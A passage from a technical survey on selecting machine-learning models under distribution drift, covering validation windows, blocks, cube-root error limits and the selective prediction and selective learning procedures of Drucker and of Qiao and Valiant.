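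The second task, predicting star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, does contain reversals. Among models trained on reviews up to early 2014, a recurrent network that reads word by word started with a lower error than a simple network that ignores word order (0.790 against 0.836), but had a higher error on later reviews (1.073 against 0.972). But the model with the lowest initial error at that cutoff also had the lowest error later, and the same was true at the early-2017 cutoff.

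Iovine and colleagues' results on satellite images clearly show the opposite. The task is to identify how a piece of land is used. On data from its own period, one method scored 32.8%, just ahead of ordinary fine-tuning (continued training on each new batch of data) at 32.5%. On later years it scored 21.3%, 5.8 points behind fine-tuning at 27.1%. Choosing by the ratio to a retrained model would not have picked the winner either. Because the ratio compares each method with a retrained copy of itself, it was highest for a third method that was slightly less accurate than fine-tuning on later years.

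Rankings change much more often in some fields than in others. *Still Fresh?* (2026) tested document-search models on snapshots of the same collection from 2024 and 2025. On two of its measures, most scores fell but the order of the models barely changed, with rank correlations of 0.978 and 0.846, which mean that about 99% and 92% of model pairs kept their order. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a live test of 12 time-series forecasting models, four different models ranked first over four consecutive weeks. Four weeks are too few to tell drift from noise, and if the four models are nearly tied, choosing the wrong one makes the forecasts only slightly worse.

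In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tried to anticipate drift by building a model for the next period instead of choosing an existing one. They updated models step by step on new data and kept each version. They then averaged the versions, shrank the latest one's parameters towards zero, or extrapolated along the line from the previous version to the latest. No method consistently beat the unmodified latest version. For news summaries, they tuned the length of the extrapolation on future data, which an operator would not have, and the best length was still often tiny or negative.

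The latest version is therefore a strong default when the candidates are successive versions of one model. Keeping it up to date also matters. On news text, the perplexity of a model trained once in January 2012 rose 30% above that of a model updated every month. Most of the public datasets used have only yearly snapshots, which gives methods that follow a trend very few points in time to learn from.

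### Earlier comparisons of validation schemes

Forecasters argued about how to score models on changing data long before language models existed. Outside forecasting, the usual method is *cross-validation*, which splits the data into parts and validates on each in turn after training on the rest. With a time series, this means training on later data to predict earlier data. *Forward validation* keeps the time order, as Seldin advises, but uses less of the data.

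Schnaubelt (2019) reviews the earlier evidence in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes*. A 2012 study by Bergmeir and Benítez found no practical harm from cross-validation on series whose behaviour stays the same. In 2017, Cerqueira and colleagues found the same for artificial series of that kind, but found that forward validation worked better on real ones. Schnaubelt suspected that slow drift explained the difference, and generated artificial series in which he could control the drift.

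He compared eight schemes by how closely each one's estimate of a model's error matched the error on the last fifth of the series. Without drift, random cross-validation did best. When the link between successive values weakened by just 10% over the whole series, random cross-validation's mean squared estimation error was more than twice that of the best forward scheme. When the link rose and fell in cycles, random cross-validation again did best, presumably because old data became relevant again and cross-validation uses more of it. On daily prices of S&P 500 shares from 1990 to 2015, random cross-validation was the worst, and the difference was around 10% of the estimated error.

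Schnaubelt also noted that an estimate with a large but constant bias still works well for selecting models, while a highly variable one does not. The monthly results of Thomas and colleagues are a practical example of this.

*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reverses the usual order. It recommends training on the newest data, right up to the moment of use, and validating on older data about as far in time from the training set as the future data will be. This improved performance about as much as a random split did, but it raised the standard deviation of the scores by 17%, compared with 154% for the random split. The approach assumes that drift backwards in time resembles drift forwards. Thomas and colleagues found otherwise in their language-model tests, where performance dropped more on text newer than the training data than on older text. Validating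 on older data may therefore overstate how well a model will hold up on future data.

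## Fixed windows and blocks: old data against too little data

Recent scores are noisy and old scores can be misleading, so the simplest compromise is a look-back window of fixed length. With a *sliding window*, the operator scores every candidate on the latest k periods, picks the best one, and repeats this one period later. With blocks, the operator scores the candidates on one block of b periods and uses the best one throughout the next block.

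The arithmetic of a sliding window is light. When a new period ends, each candidate's average changes by

(newest loss − loss from k periods earlier)/k,

but the operator must store the last k losses of every candidate to know what to subtract. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, give the same update for classification measures and point out a side effect, which is that scores can jump when an old burst leaves the window. Suppose the bank scores its fraud filters over eight weeks, and filter B normally has an error rate 0.04 below A's. In one bad week, B's error rate is 0.36 above A's. The eight-week average of A minus B falls to (7 × 0.04 − 0.36)/8 = −0.01, and the bank switches to A. Eight weeks later the bad week drops out and the bank switches back to B, although nothing unusual has happened in the meantime.

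Blocks need only one running total per candidate, which the operator resets at each boundary. They also limit how often the model in use changes, which helps if every switch requires testing or approval.

### The best length under gradual drift

Suppose the performance difference D moves by at most δ from one period to the next, and each period supplies one noisy measurement of it. As in the set-up of Han and colleagues, the window includes the current period. The oldest period in it is then k − 1 steps old, so the window average can be at most (k − 1)δ away from the current D. The random error shrinks like 1/√k. With all constants set to 1, the error in the estimate of D is about

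(k − 1)δ + 1/√k.

Adding one period to the window raises the first term by δ and lowers the second by about 1/(2k^(3/2)). The sum is smallest where these two changes are equal in size, at k = (1/(2δ))^(2/3), or about 0.63 δ^(−2/3). The error at that length is about 1.9 δ^(1/3). For δ = 0.001, the best window has about 63 periods and an error of 0.19. For δ = 0.01, it has about 14 periods and an error of 0.40.

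| Window (periods) | Random error | Total, δ = 0.001 | Total, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 14 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 63 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 250 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 2.55 |

These totals are also upper bounds on the excess risk of choosing between two models. If the models' risks differ by more than the bound, the operator picks the one with lower risk.

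Ten times faster drift shortens the best window by a factor of 4.6 but only doubles the error. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore requires drift a thousand times slower. A longer record also helps little. At δ = 0.001, an operator with 10,000 past periods can do little better with this scheme than one with 63. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a method that guards against every distribution within some radius of the weighted past data. It shows that the radius shrinks to zero as the record grows if nothing has drifted, but not if every past distribution may differ from the next one.

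More data per period reduces the error and shortens the best window. If s is the standard error of one period's measurement, the best length becomes (s/(2δ))^(2/3). The bank's investigators check 100 payments a week, so s is 0.05. If D drifted by 0.001 a week, the best window would be eight or nine weeks, with an error of about 0.025. With 10,000 payments a week, s would be 0.005 and the best window would be two weeks, with an error of 0.0045.

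If the operator chooses for the next period instead of the current one, every measurement is one step older and the error rises by δ. This increase doesn't depend on k, so the best length stays the same.

### After an abrupt change

When D jumps and then stays constant, the best window is the time since the jump, as it was for the bank. Han and colleagues show that if that time is K periods, the error is of order 1/√K. The best window therefore grows by one period at a time and resets at the next jump, which no fixed window can do.

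Suppose there is no noise and D flips from −0.04 to +0.04. The average over a k-period window stays negative until more than half the window is new, so the operator uses the wrong model for about k/2 periods, or four weeks for the bank's eight-week window. With blocks of b periods, the delay depends on when the flip occurs. If it comes in the first half of a block, most of that block's data are new and the next block gets the right model. If it comes in the second half, most of the data are old and the next block gets the wrong model too. The delay ranges from b/2 to 3b/2 periods and averages b, or eight weeks for eight-week blocks.

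A shorter window reduces the lag but makes every choice in the quiet periods noisier. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports the same tradeoff in a different task, where the goal is to raise an alarm when a deployed model's risk goes up. Smaller windows did better after abrupt changes, and larger ones did better under gradual change. The method worked across a wide range of window lengths, and the researchers chose a moderate 60 steps.

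### How much staler blocks are

Suppose sliding windows and blocks have the same length b, and D drifts steadily. With a sliding window, each prediction uses data that are 1, 2, …, b periods old, so their average age is (b + 1)/2. The first prediction in a block also uses data of average age (b + 1)/2. But the scores don't change during the block, so the data get one period older with each prediction. Averaged over the block, their age is (b + 1)/2 + (b − 1)/2 = b.

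Using blocks therefore makes the evidence up to twice as old on average. If the bakery scored its forecasters every morning on the latest 30 days, the evidence would be 15.5 days old on average. With 30-day blocks, its average age is 30 days over the whole block and 44.5 days on the last day.

The look-back window and the block can differ in length. If the owner scores models on the latest k days and switches only every b days, the data behind the current choice is on average (k + b)/2 days old, so each extra day between switches adds half a day. An owner who can only switch monthly can therefore use fresher data by scoring on the last two weeks instead of the full month, but the scores will be noisier.

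Under steady drift, the stale-data error is δ times the average age of the data, about half of the (k − 1)δ used above, which treated every period in the window as if it were as far off as the oldest. For δ = 0.001, the best sliding window is about 100 periods, with an error of 0.15, and the best block is about 63 periods, with an error of 0.19. At their best lengths, blocks therefore have about 26% more error than sliding windows, and this ratio is the same for any slow drift. The extra error seems acceptable where switching is burdensome. The block length that minimises loss over a whole run requires a separate calculation.

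Late results make the evidence even older. A bank may learn only weeks afterwards that a payment was fraudulent, and a mortgage can take years to default. Counting unresolved cases as harmless makes the newest periods look better than they are. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026), in *Drift or Immaturity?*, trained classifiers on mortgage records labelled this way. For the six youngest years of loans, the predicted default rates were too low, with a median error of 59–66%. Such labels would also distort a comparison of models by favouring those that raise fewer alarms. Waiting s periods for final results avoids the distortion but adds s periods to the average age of the data. Yin and colleagues instead keep the young loans and correct for the share of defaults that should have appeared by that age.

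### Why no method beats the cube root

Using the same data more cleverly can lower the constants in these figures, but it can't improve on the order δ^(1/3). Comparing two possible histories shows why. In both, models A and B were equally good until 100 periods ago. Since then, D has risen by 0.001 per period in one history and fallen by 0.001 per period in the other. D is now +0.1 or −0.1, so the right choice in one history is wrong in the other.

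It is hard to tell from the data which history is the real one. Each period gives one measurement with a standard error of 1, and its expected value differs between the histories by 0.002 just after the split and by 0.2 now. The best possible test gives later measurements more weight, and with normally distributed noise it is still wrong 28% of the time. Any selection rule amounts to such a test, so in at least one of the histories it picks the worse model with a probability of at least 28%, for an expected excess risk of at least 0.028.

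If the histories had split 30 periods ago, the operator could hardly tell them apart (the best test would be wrong 46% of the time), but the loss from a wrong choice would be only 0.03. With a split 300 periods ago, the loss would be 0.3, but the test would almost never fail. The evidence for one history over the other grows like δ²r³, where r is the number of periods since the split. It becomes useful when r reaches about δ^(−2/3), by which time D has moved by δ × δ^(−2/3) = δ^(1/3). The floor of 0.028 is about a seventh of the 0.19 that a fixed window achieves, and both scale as δ^(1/3).

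Barve and Long (1996) proved the first limit of this order, for learning yes-or-no rules, in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*. The construction above simplifies one from Mazzetto and Upfal's *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023), which uses a family of histories that share a past and then diverge.

*Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* shows that such bad luck need not be rare by constructing a sequence of many such episodes. Each episode starts and ends at the same distribution, so nothing learned in one helps in the next, and the average error over an arbitrarily long run is still of cube-root order.

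Yin and colleagues prove a related limit on estimating event rates, such as default rates, from n cases per period. If results are final, the drift is slow and the record is long, then for any estimator, some permitted drift gives at least a 9% chance of missing the current rate by roughly half of (δp(1 − p)/(2n))^(1/3) or more, where p is the highest rate allowed. Eight times as much data per period therefore only halves this minimum error.

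### Where the rate came from

The theory began with *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994), which studies how to learn a rule that changes over time. In its model, inputs come from one fixed, unknown distribution, and a yes-or-no rule labels them without noise. Between consecutive examples, the rule may change on at most a share Δ of the inputs. The learner uses only the most recent examples and predicts with the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them, which is ERM on a sliding window.

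Their results depend on the *VC dimension* d of the class of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For m finished models, d is at most log₂ m, so it is at most 3 for ten models and 9 for a thousand. Helmbold and Long show that a learner can keep its error below ε if Δ is at most of order ε²/d, up to a logarithm. For some classes, no algorithm can do this when the drift is faster than order ε²/d. The error is thus of order √(dΔ), which for slow drift is much smaller than an error of order Δ^(1/3).

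The difference comes from the noise-free labels. When some rule fits the recent past almost perfectly, about d/ε examples are enough to detect a rule with error ε. The labelling rule changes by up to dΔ/ε over that window, which must stay below ε, so Δ can be as large as ε²/d. When labels are noisy, telling the candidate rules apart takes about d/ε² examples. The same argument then allows only Δ = ε³/d, which gives ε = (dΔ)^(1/3). An earlier version, *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples* (Helmbold and Long, 1991), had one algorithm that tolerated drift of order ε² but needed too much computing, and a more practical one that tolerated only order ε³.

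Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, let the joint distribution of inputs and labels change, which covers shifting inputs and noisy labels. In this setting, Barve and Long showed that drift of order ε³/d per step, reduced by a logarithmic factor, is slow enough for learning, and that drift faster than order ε³/d is too fast. Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, removed the logarithmic factor, so the two conditions match up to a constant.

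The results above measure drift by how much the data change, whereas *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) uses an earlier form of Kuznetsov and Mohri's discrepancy. For ERM on the last r examples, its bound on excess risk has two terms that shrink like 1/√r and a drift term of (r + 1)Δ. The best r again gives an error of order (dΔ)^(1/3), but this result holds for any bounded loss and uses a less strict measure of drift.

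A limit on drift per step is still pessimistic, because it allows every step to move in the same direction. Mazzetto and Upfal give an example in which a small share Δ of the probability is redistributed over the possible outcomes at every step while the rest stays fixed. Consecutive distributions can differ by Δ, but no two distributions in the record differ by more than that. Old data are then hardly worse than new data, and with a long enough record the error falls to order Δ. Similarly, suppose D jitters within a band of width 0.01. The per-step formula gives a window of 14 periods and an error bound of 0.40, but averaging 10,000 periods would reduce the error to about 0.02.

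Mazzetto and Upfal's theorem therefore uses a limit on the distance between each past period and the present. If that distance grows like u^α × Δ after u steps, as Baranovski assumes, the error is of order Δ^(1/(2α + 1)) for a fixed number of outcomes. Steady drift has α = 1, so the error is of order the cube root of Δ. A difference that wanders at random typically grows in proportion to the square root of the elapsed time, so α is ½ and the error is of order √Δ. With constants of 1 and Δ = 0.001, the best window for random wandering would be 1,000 periods and the error 0.06, compared with 63 periods and 0.19 for steady drift.

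The loss function can also improve the rate. According to *Beyond Discrepancy* (2026), drift enters the excess risk of a linear regression with squared loss as the square of the bias. The sum to minimise is then roughly 1/k + (kδ)². The best k is still of order δ^(−2/3), but the excess risk is of order δ^(2/3), which at δ = 0.001 is about a tenth of the cube-root figure. This result applies to fitting one model to drifting data. The lower bound remains for choosing between two finished models, where the excess risk of a wrong choice is the full difference between their risks.

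### The missing number

Every best length above depends on δ, which the operator doesn't know. A moderately wrong length does little harm. At δ = 0.001, a window half or twice the best length raises the error by 11% to 14%. Larger mistakes do more harm, especially when the window is too long. An operator who picks the best window for δ = 0.01 when δ is actually 0.001 has too short a window and gets an error of 0.28 instead of 0.19. One who picks the best window for δ = 0.001 when δ is actually 0.01 has too long a window and gets 0.75 instead of 0.40.

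Measuring δ from the same data doesn't work either. If a straight line is fitted to k measurements, each with a standard error of 1, the standard error of its slope is about √(12/k³). At the best window length for steady drift, k^(3/2) = 1/(2δ), so the slope's standard error is about 7δ, which is too large to detect the drift within the window. Measuring a δ of 0.001 to within half its size would take about 360 periods, nearly six times the best window, and the drift would have to stay constant throughout.

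Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, call the assumption of a known drift limit δ unrealistic and algorithms that rely on it "not usable in practice". That is too harsh when an operator roughly knows the pace of change, since being off by a factor of two matters little, but few operators know δ even to within a factor of ten. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm, like that of Han and colleagues, needs no estimate of δ because it sets the window length by comparing estimates from shorter and longer windows.

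## Predicting the next window without assumptions about the data

Each of the best window lengths above depends on a limit on the drift. A forecast made at a random time, over a random horizon, can have a guarantee without such a limit, even if an adversary chose the data in advance.

The simplest version involves one model. Let x₁, …, xₙ be numbers between 0 and 1, such as a fraud filter's loss on each payment. At some point the forecaster predicts the average of the next w numbers, and the penalty is the squared error. If the forecast is the average of the last w numbers, its error is the filter's past-future gap. Always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so a guarantee is only interesting if it is lower than that.

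### Any fixed window can be defeated

Suppose a sequence alternates between eight 0s and eight 1s. At each block boundary, a forecaster uses the average of the last eight steps to predict the average of the next eight. It predicts 0 just before eight 1s and 1 just before eight 0s, so the squared error is always 1, the worst possible. Forecasting at every step lowers the average squared error to about a third, still four times the error of always predicting 0.5. A 16-step window would work on this sequence but fail in the same way on blocks of 16.

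A cleverer forecaster might notice the regular alternation, so Qiao and Valiant use a random sequence. For a forecaster that always predicts the average of the next w values, they divide the sequence into blocks of w/2 steps and toss a coin for each block to set its values to all 0 or all 1. Every prediction window then contains at least one whole block, none of which the forecaster has seen. That block fills half the window, and its value has a variance of 1/4, so the window's average has a variance of at least 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. No forecast can therefore have an expected squared error below 1/16.

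Fixing the time of the forecast in advance is just as bad, because a single coin toss can set every value after that time, and the error is then at least 1/4. Choosing the time freely does not help either if the forecast must cover everything that remains. The adversary can divide the sequence into blocks, with the first covering half of it, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on. From any starting point, some unseen block fills at least a quarter of the rest, so the error is at least 1/64. An operator who can choose the day to install a model but can never replace it faces this problem.

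### Choosing the moment and the horizon at random

Drucker (2011), in *High-Confidence Predictions under Adversarial Uncertainty*, introduces the remedy, choosing the time at random, with a frog that wants to cross a road. Suppose at most one car will pass. Any fixed rule can fail. For example, a frog that crosses in the tenth minute if no car has come yet is run over if the car comes in that minute. A frog that picks one of the first 100 minutes at random is run over with a probability of at most 1%, whenever the car comes, because the car's arrival time does not depend on the frog's choice.

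Drucker applied the same idea to forecasting averages. Qiao and Valiant call the general problem *selective prediction* and analyse the same procedure. For a sequence of n = 2^K values it has four steps:

1. Pick a block length w at random from the K lengths 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(K−1).
2. Cut the sequence into blocks of w values, pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, and pick one pair at random.
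3. Wait until the first block of that pair is over, and compute its average.
4. Predict that the second block will have the same average.

If n is not a power of two, the forecaster uses the largest power of two below n. It makes only one forecast, which depends only on the last w values.

Here is the procedure on the eight values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, where K is 3.

| Block length | Paired block averages | Squared differences | Mean |
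|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0, 1), (0.5, 1) | 1, 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.75) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The means sum to 0.9375. The forecaster picks each block length with probability 1/3, so the expected squared error is 0.9375/3, or about 0.31.

### Why the errors sum to at most one

The sum in this example follows a general rule. If two neighbouring blocks of equal length have averages a and b, replacing both averages with their midpoint moves each by half their difference. This lowers the variance of the list of averages, and the pair contributes ((a − b)/2)² to the fall. The squared forecast error for the pair is (a − b)², four times as much.

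The n single values have variance V. Each round of averaging neighbouring pairs reduces the variance by a quarter of the mean squared error at that block length. After K rounds only the overall average is left, and its variance is zero, so the mean squared errors over all K lengths sum to exactly 4V. In the example, the variance falls from 0.234 to 0.172, then to 0.016 and then to 0, and the mean squared errors sum to 0.9375, four times the initial variance.

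Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the sum is at most 1. Since the forecaster picks each length with probability 1/K,

expected squared error = 4V/K ≤ 1/K = 1/log₂ n.

Qiao and Valiant prove this bound by induction on K. Drucker's earlier proof follows a random walk that starts at the overall average, moves to the average of one half of the sequence, then to the average of one half of that half, and so on down to a single value. The steps are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the endpoint. Drucker bounds that variance by 1 instead of 1/4 and so gets 4/K.

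Because the error equals 4V/K exactly, an adversary can't increase it for a given variance, only choose the block lengths where it occurs. The table gives the mean squared error at each length for three sequences of 64 values.

| Block length | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating blocks of four 0s and four 1s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fair coin tosses (expected values) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.98 |
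| Steady rise from 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.258 | 0.34 |

Individual coin tosses are unpredictable, but the average of a long block of them is easy to predict. A steady trend is easier to predict over short windows than long ones. For the alternating blocks, the forecast is always wrong when the window is the same length as the blocks and always right at any other length.

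Others have found related regularities. In *Chasing Ghosts* (2014), Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz use a "local repetition lemma" to show that any sufficiently long bounded sequence has some repetition at some scale. In *Expected correlation in time-series analysis* (2025), MacMillan, Hilditch and Ouellette conclude from the density-prediction procedure that a system observed at several time scales must show some correlation between nearby values. They propose this unavoidable correlation as the baseline for judging whether a real series is unusually orderly.

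### How much the guarantee is worth

A million steps contain 19 full doublings, so the bound on the expected squared error is 1/19, or about 0.05. That corresponds to a typical error of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is lower than the one for always predicting 0.5 only when the sequence is longer than 16 steps. Halving the bound requires squaring the length of the sequence, so reducing it from 0.05 to 0.025 takes about a trillion steps.

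For a filter that errs on 30% of payments, V is 0.21 and the bound over a million payments is about 0.044, which corresponds to a typical miss of 0.21. The bank's two filters differ by 0.04, so a worst-case guarantee of this size cannot help tell them apart. On most real data, though, the forecasts would be much better than the worst case, except at the shortest horizons.

A small average error can still include some very large errors. With alternating blocks over 2²⁰ steps, 19 forecasts in 20 are perfect and the other is completely wrong. For an arbitrary sequence, the same argument guarantees a forecast within 0.1 of the true average nine times out of ten only after 1,000 doublings, or 2^1000 steps, which is more than any data stream will ever have.

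The guarantee does not cover a moment or a horizon fixed in advance. It therefore does not apply to a bank that wants the error rate for next week, or to a forecaster who draws a horizon of 4,096 steps and then switches to a day ahead because that would be more useful.

*Worst-Case Analysis for Randomly Collected Data* (Chen, Valiant and Valiant, 2019) also gives a guarantee of the same order when the moment and the horizon come from a known random process outside the forecaster's control. The guarantee would cover a service whose customers ask for forecasts at random times, with horizons spread evenly over the doublings. The data still must not react to the forecaster's actions, so the guarantee doesn't cover fraudsters who watch which payments the bank stops and adjust their methods.

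Qiao and Valiant show that the same procedure can forecast more than plain averages, including the lowest average loss that any single candidate will achieve in the next window. Because one model must be used for the whole window, the lowest average loss over two joined blocks is never below the average of the lowest losses for each block. A similar proof then gives an error bound of 4/K, however many candidates there are. Over a million steps, 4/K is about 0.21, barely better than always answering 0.5. The forecast estimates how well the best candidate will do but doesn't identify it, and the guarantee for choosing a model on the same principle weakens as candidates are added.

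### No method can do much better

The procedure fixes its prediction time and horizon before any data arrive. Qiao and Valiant prove that a forecaster who instead watches the sequence and waits for a calm period gains at most a constant factor. Their proof constructs random sequences that are hard to predict at every scale at once.

The construction is a binary tree with K generations below the root, and the 2^K nodes in the last generation are the values of the sequence. The root has the value 1/2. Every node in generation j takes one of two values, 1/2 ± √j/(2√K), with probabilities chosen so that its expected value equals its parent's value. With K = 4, the first generation is at 0.25 or 0.75, the second at about 0.15 or 0.85, and the fourth at 0 or 1. Nodes usually stay on the same side of 1/2 as their parent, so long stretches of the sequence have high or low averages, but some nodes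 switch sides in every generation.

The variance of a node given its parent is 1/(4K) in every generation. Whatever the forecaster has seen, any window it picks contains all the descendants of some node about which it knows at most the parent's value, and those descendants fill at least a quarter of the window. The window's average therefore has a remaining variance of at least (1/4)² × 1/(4K) = 1/(64K).

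This answered Drucker's open question of whether a cleverer strategy could reach a given accuracy within a much shorter sequence. None can, because the length must grow exponentially as the permitted squared error shrinks. The lower and upper bounds on the error still differ by a large constant factor. For a million steps, the lower bound is about 0.0008 and the procedure's guarantee is 0.05.

Better use of the past can close some of that gap. The procedure weights the last w values equally and ignores everything earlier. Chen and colleagues compute separate weights on all past values for each moment and horizon, with a worst-case error at most π/2 (about 1.57) times that of the best possible weights. In their experiment, this cut the error by a factor of two to three compared with averaging the last w values, but the error still fell only like 1/log n.

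### When forecasts can start only at certain times

Most operators can't forecast whenever they like. In *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity*, the forecaster can start a prediction only at certain points but can choose its horizon. These points divide the sequence into m blocks of various lengths, and the arrangement of the blocks determines how small the error can be.

If all the blocks have the same length, the doubling procedure works on whole blocks as it did on single values, and the bound is 1/log₂ m. For example, a bakery that can start a forecast only at the beginning of one of 64 months gets a bound of 1/6. Having daily data within each month doesn't improve this bound. The paper proves a lower bound of order 1/log m for any layout with m blocks, so equal spacing is the best layout up to a constant factor.

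Slightly unequal blocks weaken the bound only a little. The procedure is the same, except that it moves into the first or second half of a stretch with a probability proportional to that half's length. If the longest block is at most C times the shortest, the bound is multiplied by (C + 1)²/(4C). The increase is about 0.3% for calendar months of 28 to 31 days and 12.5% for blocks that differ by a factor of two.

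When blocks have very unequal lengths, the paper measures their *approximate uniformity*, U. This is the largest ratio, over all runs of consecutive blocks, of a run's total length to the length of its longest block. For m equal blocks, U is m. The forecaster can take the run with the largest ratio and join neighbouring blocks until each joined block is at least as long as the run's longest original block. The lengths of the joined blocks then differ by less than a factor of two, and there are at least about U/2 of them. Applying the procedure to the joined blocks gives an error of order 1/log U.

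A low U can make accurate forecasts impossible. Suppose an operator may forecast only on launching a system, then after 1 day, after 2 more days, after 4 more, and so on, with each gap twice the one before. In any run of these gaps, the last is longer than all the earlier ones together, so U is below 2. Suppose also that one coin toss per gap sets all the values in it to 0 or all to 1. One or two unseen gaps then make up most of any forecast window, and the window's average has a variance above 1/16. This remains true however long the sequence is, whereas with free choice of the start, the guarantee is below 1/16 after 2¹⁷ steps.

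Having many starting points is not enough either. Suppose the first stage of a sequence is three blocks of length 1, and each later stage puts a new block between two copies of the previous stage. The new block is as long as one copy, so it has length 3 in the second stage and 9 in the third. After twelve stages the sequence has 531,441 steps and 8,191 blocks, but U is still only 3, because every long run contains a block that makes up at least a third of it. The paper's floor of 1/(16U²) is therefore 1/144 for this layout, however many stages are added.

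Random starting points are much less troublesome. Suppose each of a million steps is a permitted start with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Almost certainly no gap between starts exceeds 277 steps, so U is at least about 3,600. Joining the blocks then gives a bound of about 0.11, roughly twice the bound with complete freedom. The paper shows that, with high probability, its upper and lower bounds for such random starts agree up to a constant factor. The result also holds when the probabilities vary over time, as long as they don't switch between rising and falling too often relative to the expected number of starts.

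For other layouts the two bounds can be far apart, since 1/log U is much larger than 1/U². No bound that depends only on U can close this gap. The paper constructs layouts with arbitrarily large U where the error is only of order 1/U, well below 1/log U. Each has a long block in the middle that takes up a small share of the total, with scaled copies of a smaller layout on both sides. The forecaster uses the left side to predict the right side and skips the block in between. An exact measure of how hard a layout is would have to account for such skipping, and nobody has found one yet.

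## Choosing a model for the next window from recent data only

The random-scale procedure forecasts one number, such as a fraud filter's average loss. Qiao and Valiant extended the problem to choosing among several models, as a bank with several filters must do. In *selective learning*, an adversary may fix the whole sequence of n data points in advance, and the learner sees them one at a time. At a single time of its choosing, the learner picks a window length w and one of m candidate models, which then makes every prediction for the next w steps. The excess risk compares that model's loss with the best candidate's loss on the same steps, and all losses lie between 0 and 1.

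In their later paper, Qiao and Valiant have in mind operators who can choose when to install a model but find it too expensive to replace soon afterwards. Qiao and Valiant also point out that one decision tree is easier to interpret than a system that keeps switching between several.

Choosing a model gets harder as m grows, and how much harder depends on the rule.

### Picking the recent winner

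The obvious rule is ERM on the last w steps. The learner draws a block length w and a pair of neighbouring blocks at random, as in the forecasting procedure. It then uses the model with the lowest average loss on the first block throughout the second. This rule has *bounded recall*, meaning that its choice for the next w steps depends only on the last w steps.

A guarantee follows from two earlier results. The excess risk is at most twice the largest past-future gap among the candidates. For any single model, the expected squared gap is at most 1/K, where K = log₂ n is the number of doublings in the sequence. The largest of m squared gaps cannot exceed their sum, so its expected value is at most m/K. The expected size of a gap is at most the square root of its expected square, which gives

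expected excess risk ≤ 2√(m/K).

With 2²⁰ steps (about a million), the bound is 0.63 for two models and 1.79 for 16. The bound for 16 models is no guarantee, because excess risk can't exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only when the number of doublings K is greater than 4m, where m is the number of models, so 16 models need more than 64 doublings.

This is much worse than ordinary validation on a fixed distribution, where the margin grows only with the square root of log m. The difference comes from replacing the largest squared gap with the sum of all m squared gaps. Each model's mean squared gaps over the K block lengths sum to at most 1, so a model can have large gaps at only a few lengths. But if those lengths differ from model to model, some model has a misleading record at whatever length the learner draws. If all the models had their large gaps at the same length, the learner would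 rarely draw that length and m would hardly matter.

Qiao and Valiant's first paper shows that an adversary can arrange this. Here is their construction for three models and eight steps, with rounded losses.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
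| Model 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the learner scores the models on step 1 to predict step 2, it picks model 1, whose loss then rises from 0.08 to 1, while model 2's stays at 0.17. If it scores them on steps 1–2, it picks model 2, which narrowly beats model 3 but then has a loss of 1 on steps 3–4. If it scores them on steps 1–4, it picks model 3 just before that model's run of low losses ends. The small differences between 0.08, 0.17 and 0.25 break each near-tie in favour of the model that is about to fail.

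The same pattern extends to K models over 2^K steps, and Qiao and Valiant prove that ERM's expected excess risk is then at least 1/8, however large K is. The actual value is higher, about 0.82 for 20 models and 2^20 steps, while picking a model at random would give about 0.41.

### Softening the choice

In the example, ERM acts on very small differences in past loss. Qiao and Valiant's later paper replaces the hard choice with a random one that favours low losses:

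1. Draw a block length w and a pair of neighbouring blocks at random, as before.
2. During the first block, compute each model's average loss, uᵢ for model i.
3. Give model i the weight exp(−αuᵢ), where α is a positive number set beforehand.
4. Draw one model at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
5. Use that model throughout the second block.

With α = 0, every model is equally likely to be chosen. As α grows, the rule approaches ERM. The best α for the guarantee is of order √(log n × log m), which is about 9 for 16 models and 2²⁰ steps, ignoring constants. At that value, a model whose past loss is 0.1 higher than the leader's is 41% as likely to be chosen as the leader, and one whose loss is 0.01 higher is 91% as likely.

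Suppose one of ten models has a past loss of 0.30 and the other nine have 0.31. In the next window, the leader's loss jumps to 1 and the others' losses stay the same. ERM picks the former leader, so its excess risk is 0.69. With α = 9, the soft rule picks that model 11% of the time, so its expected excess risk is about 0.07. In the 20-model construction above, the soft rule's expected excess risk is a little under 0.3, lower than that of ERM or a random pick.

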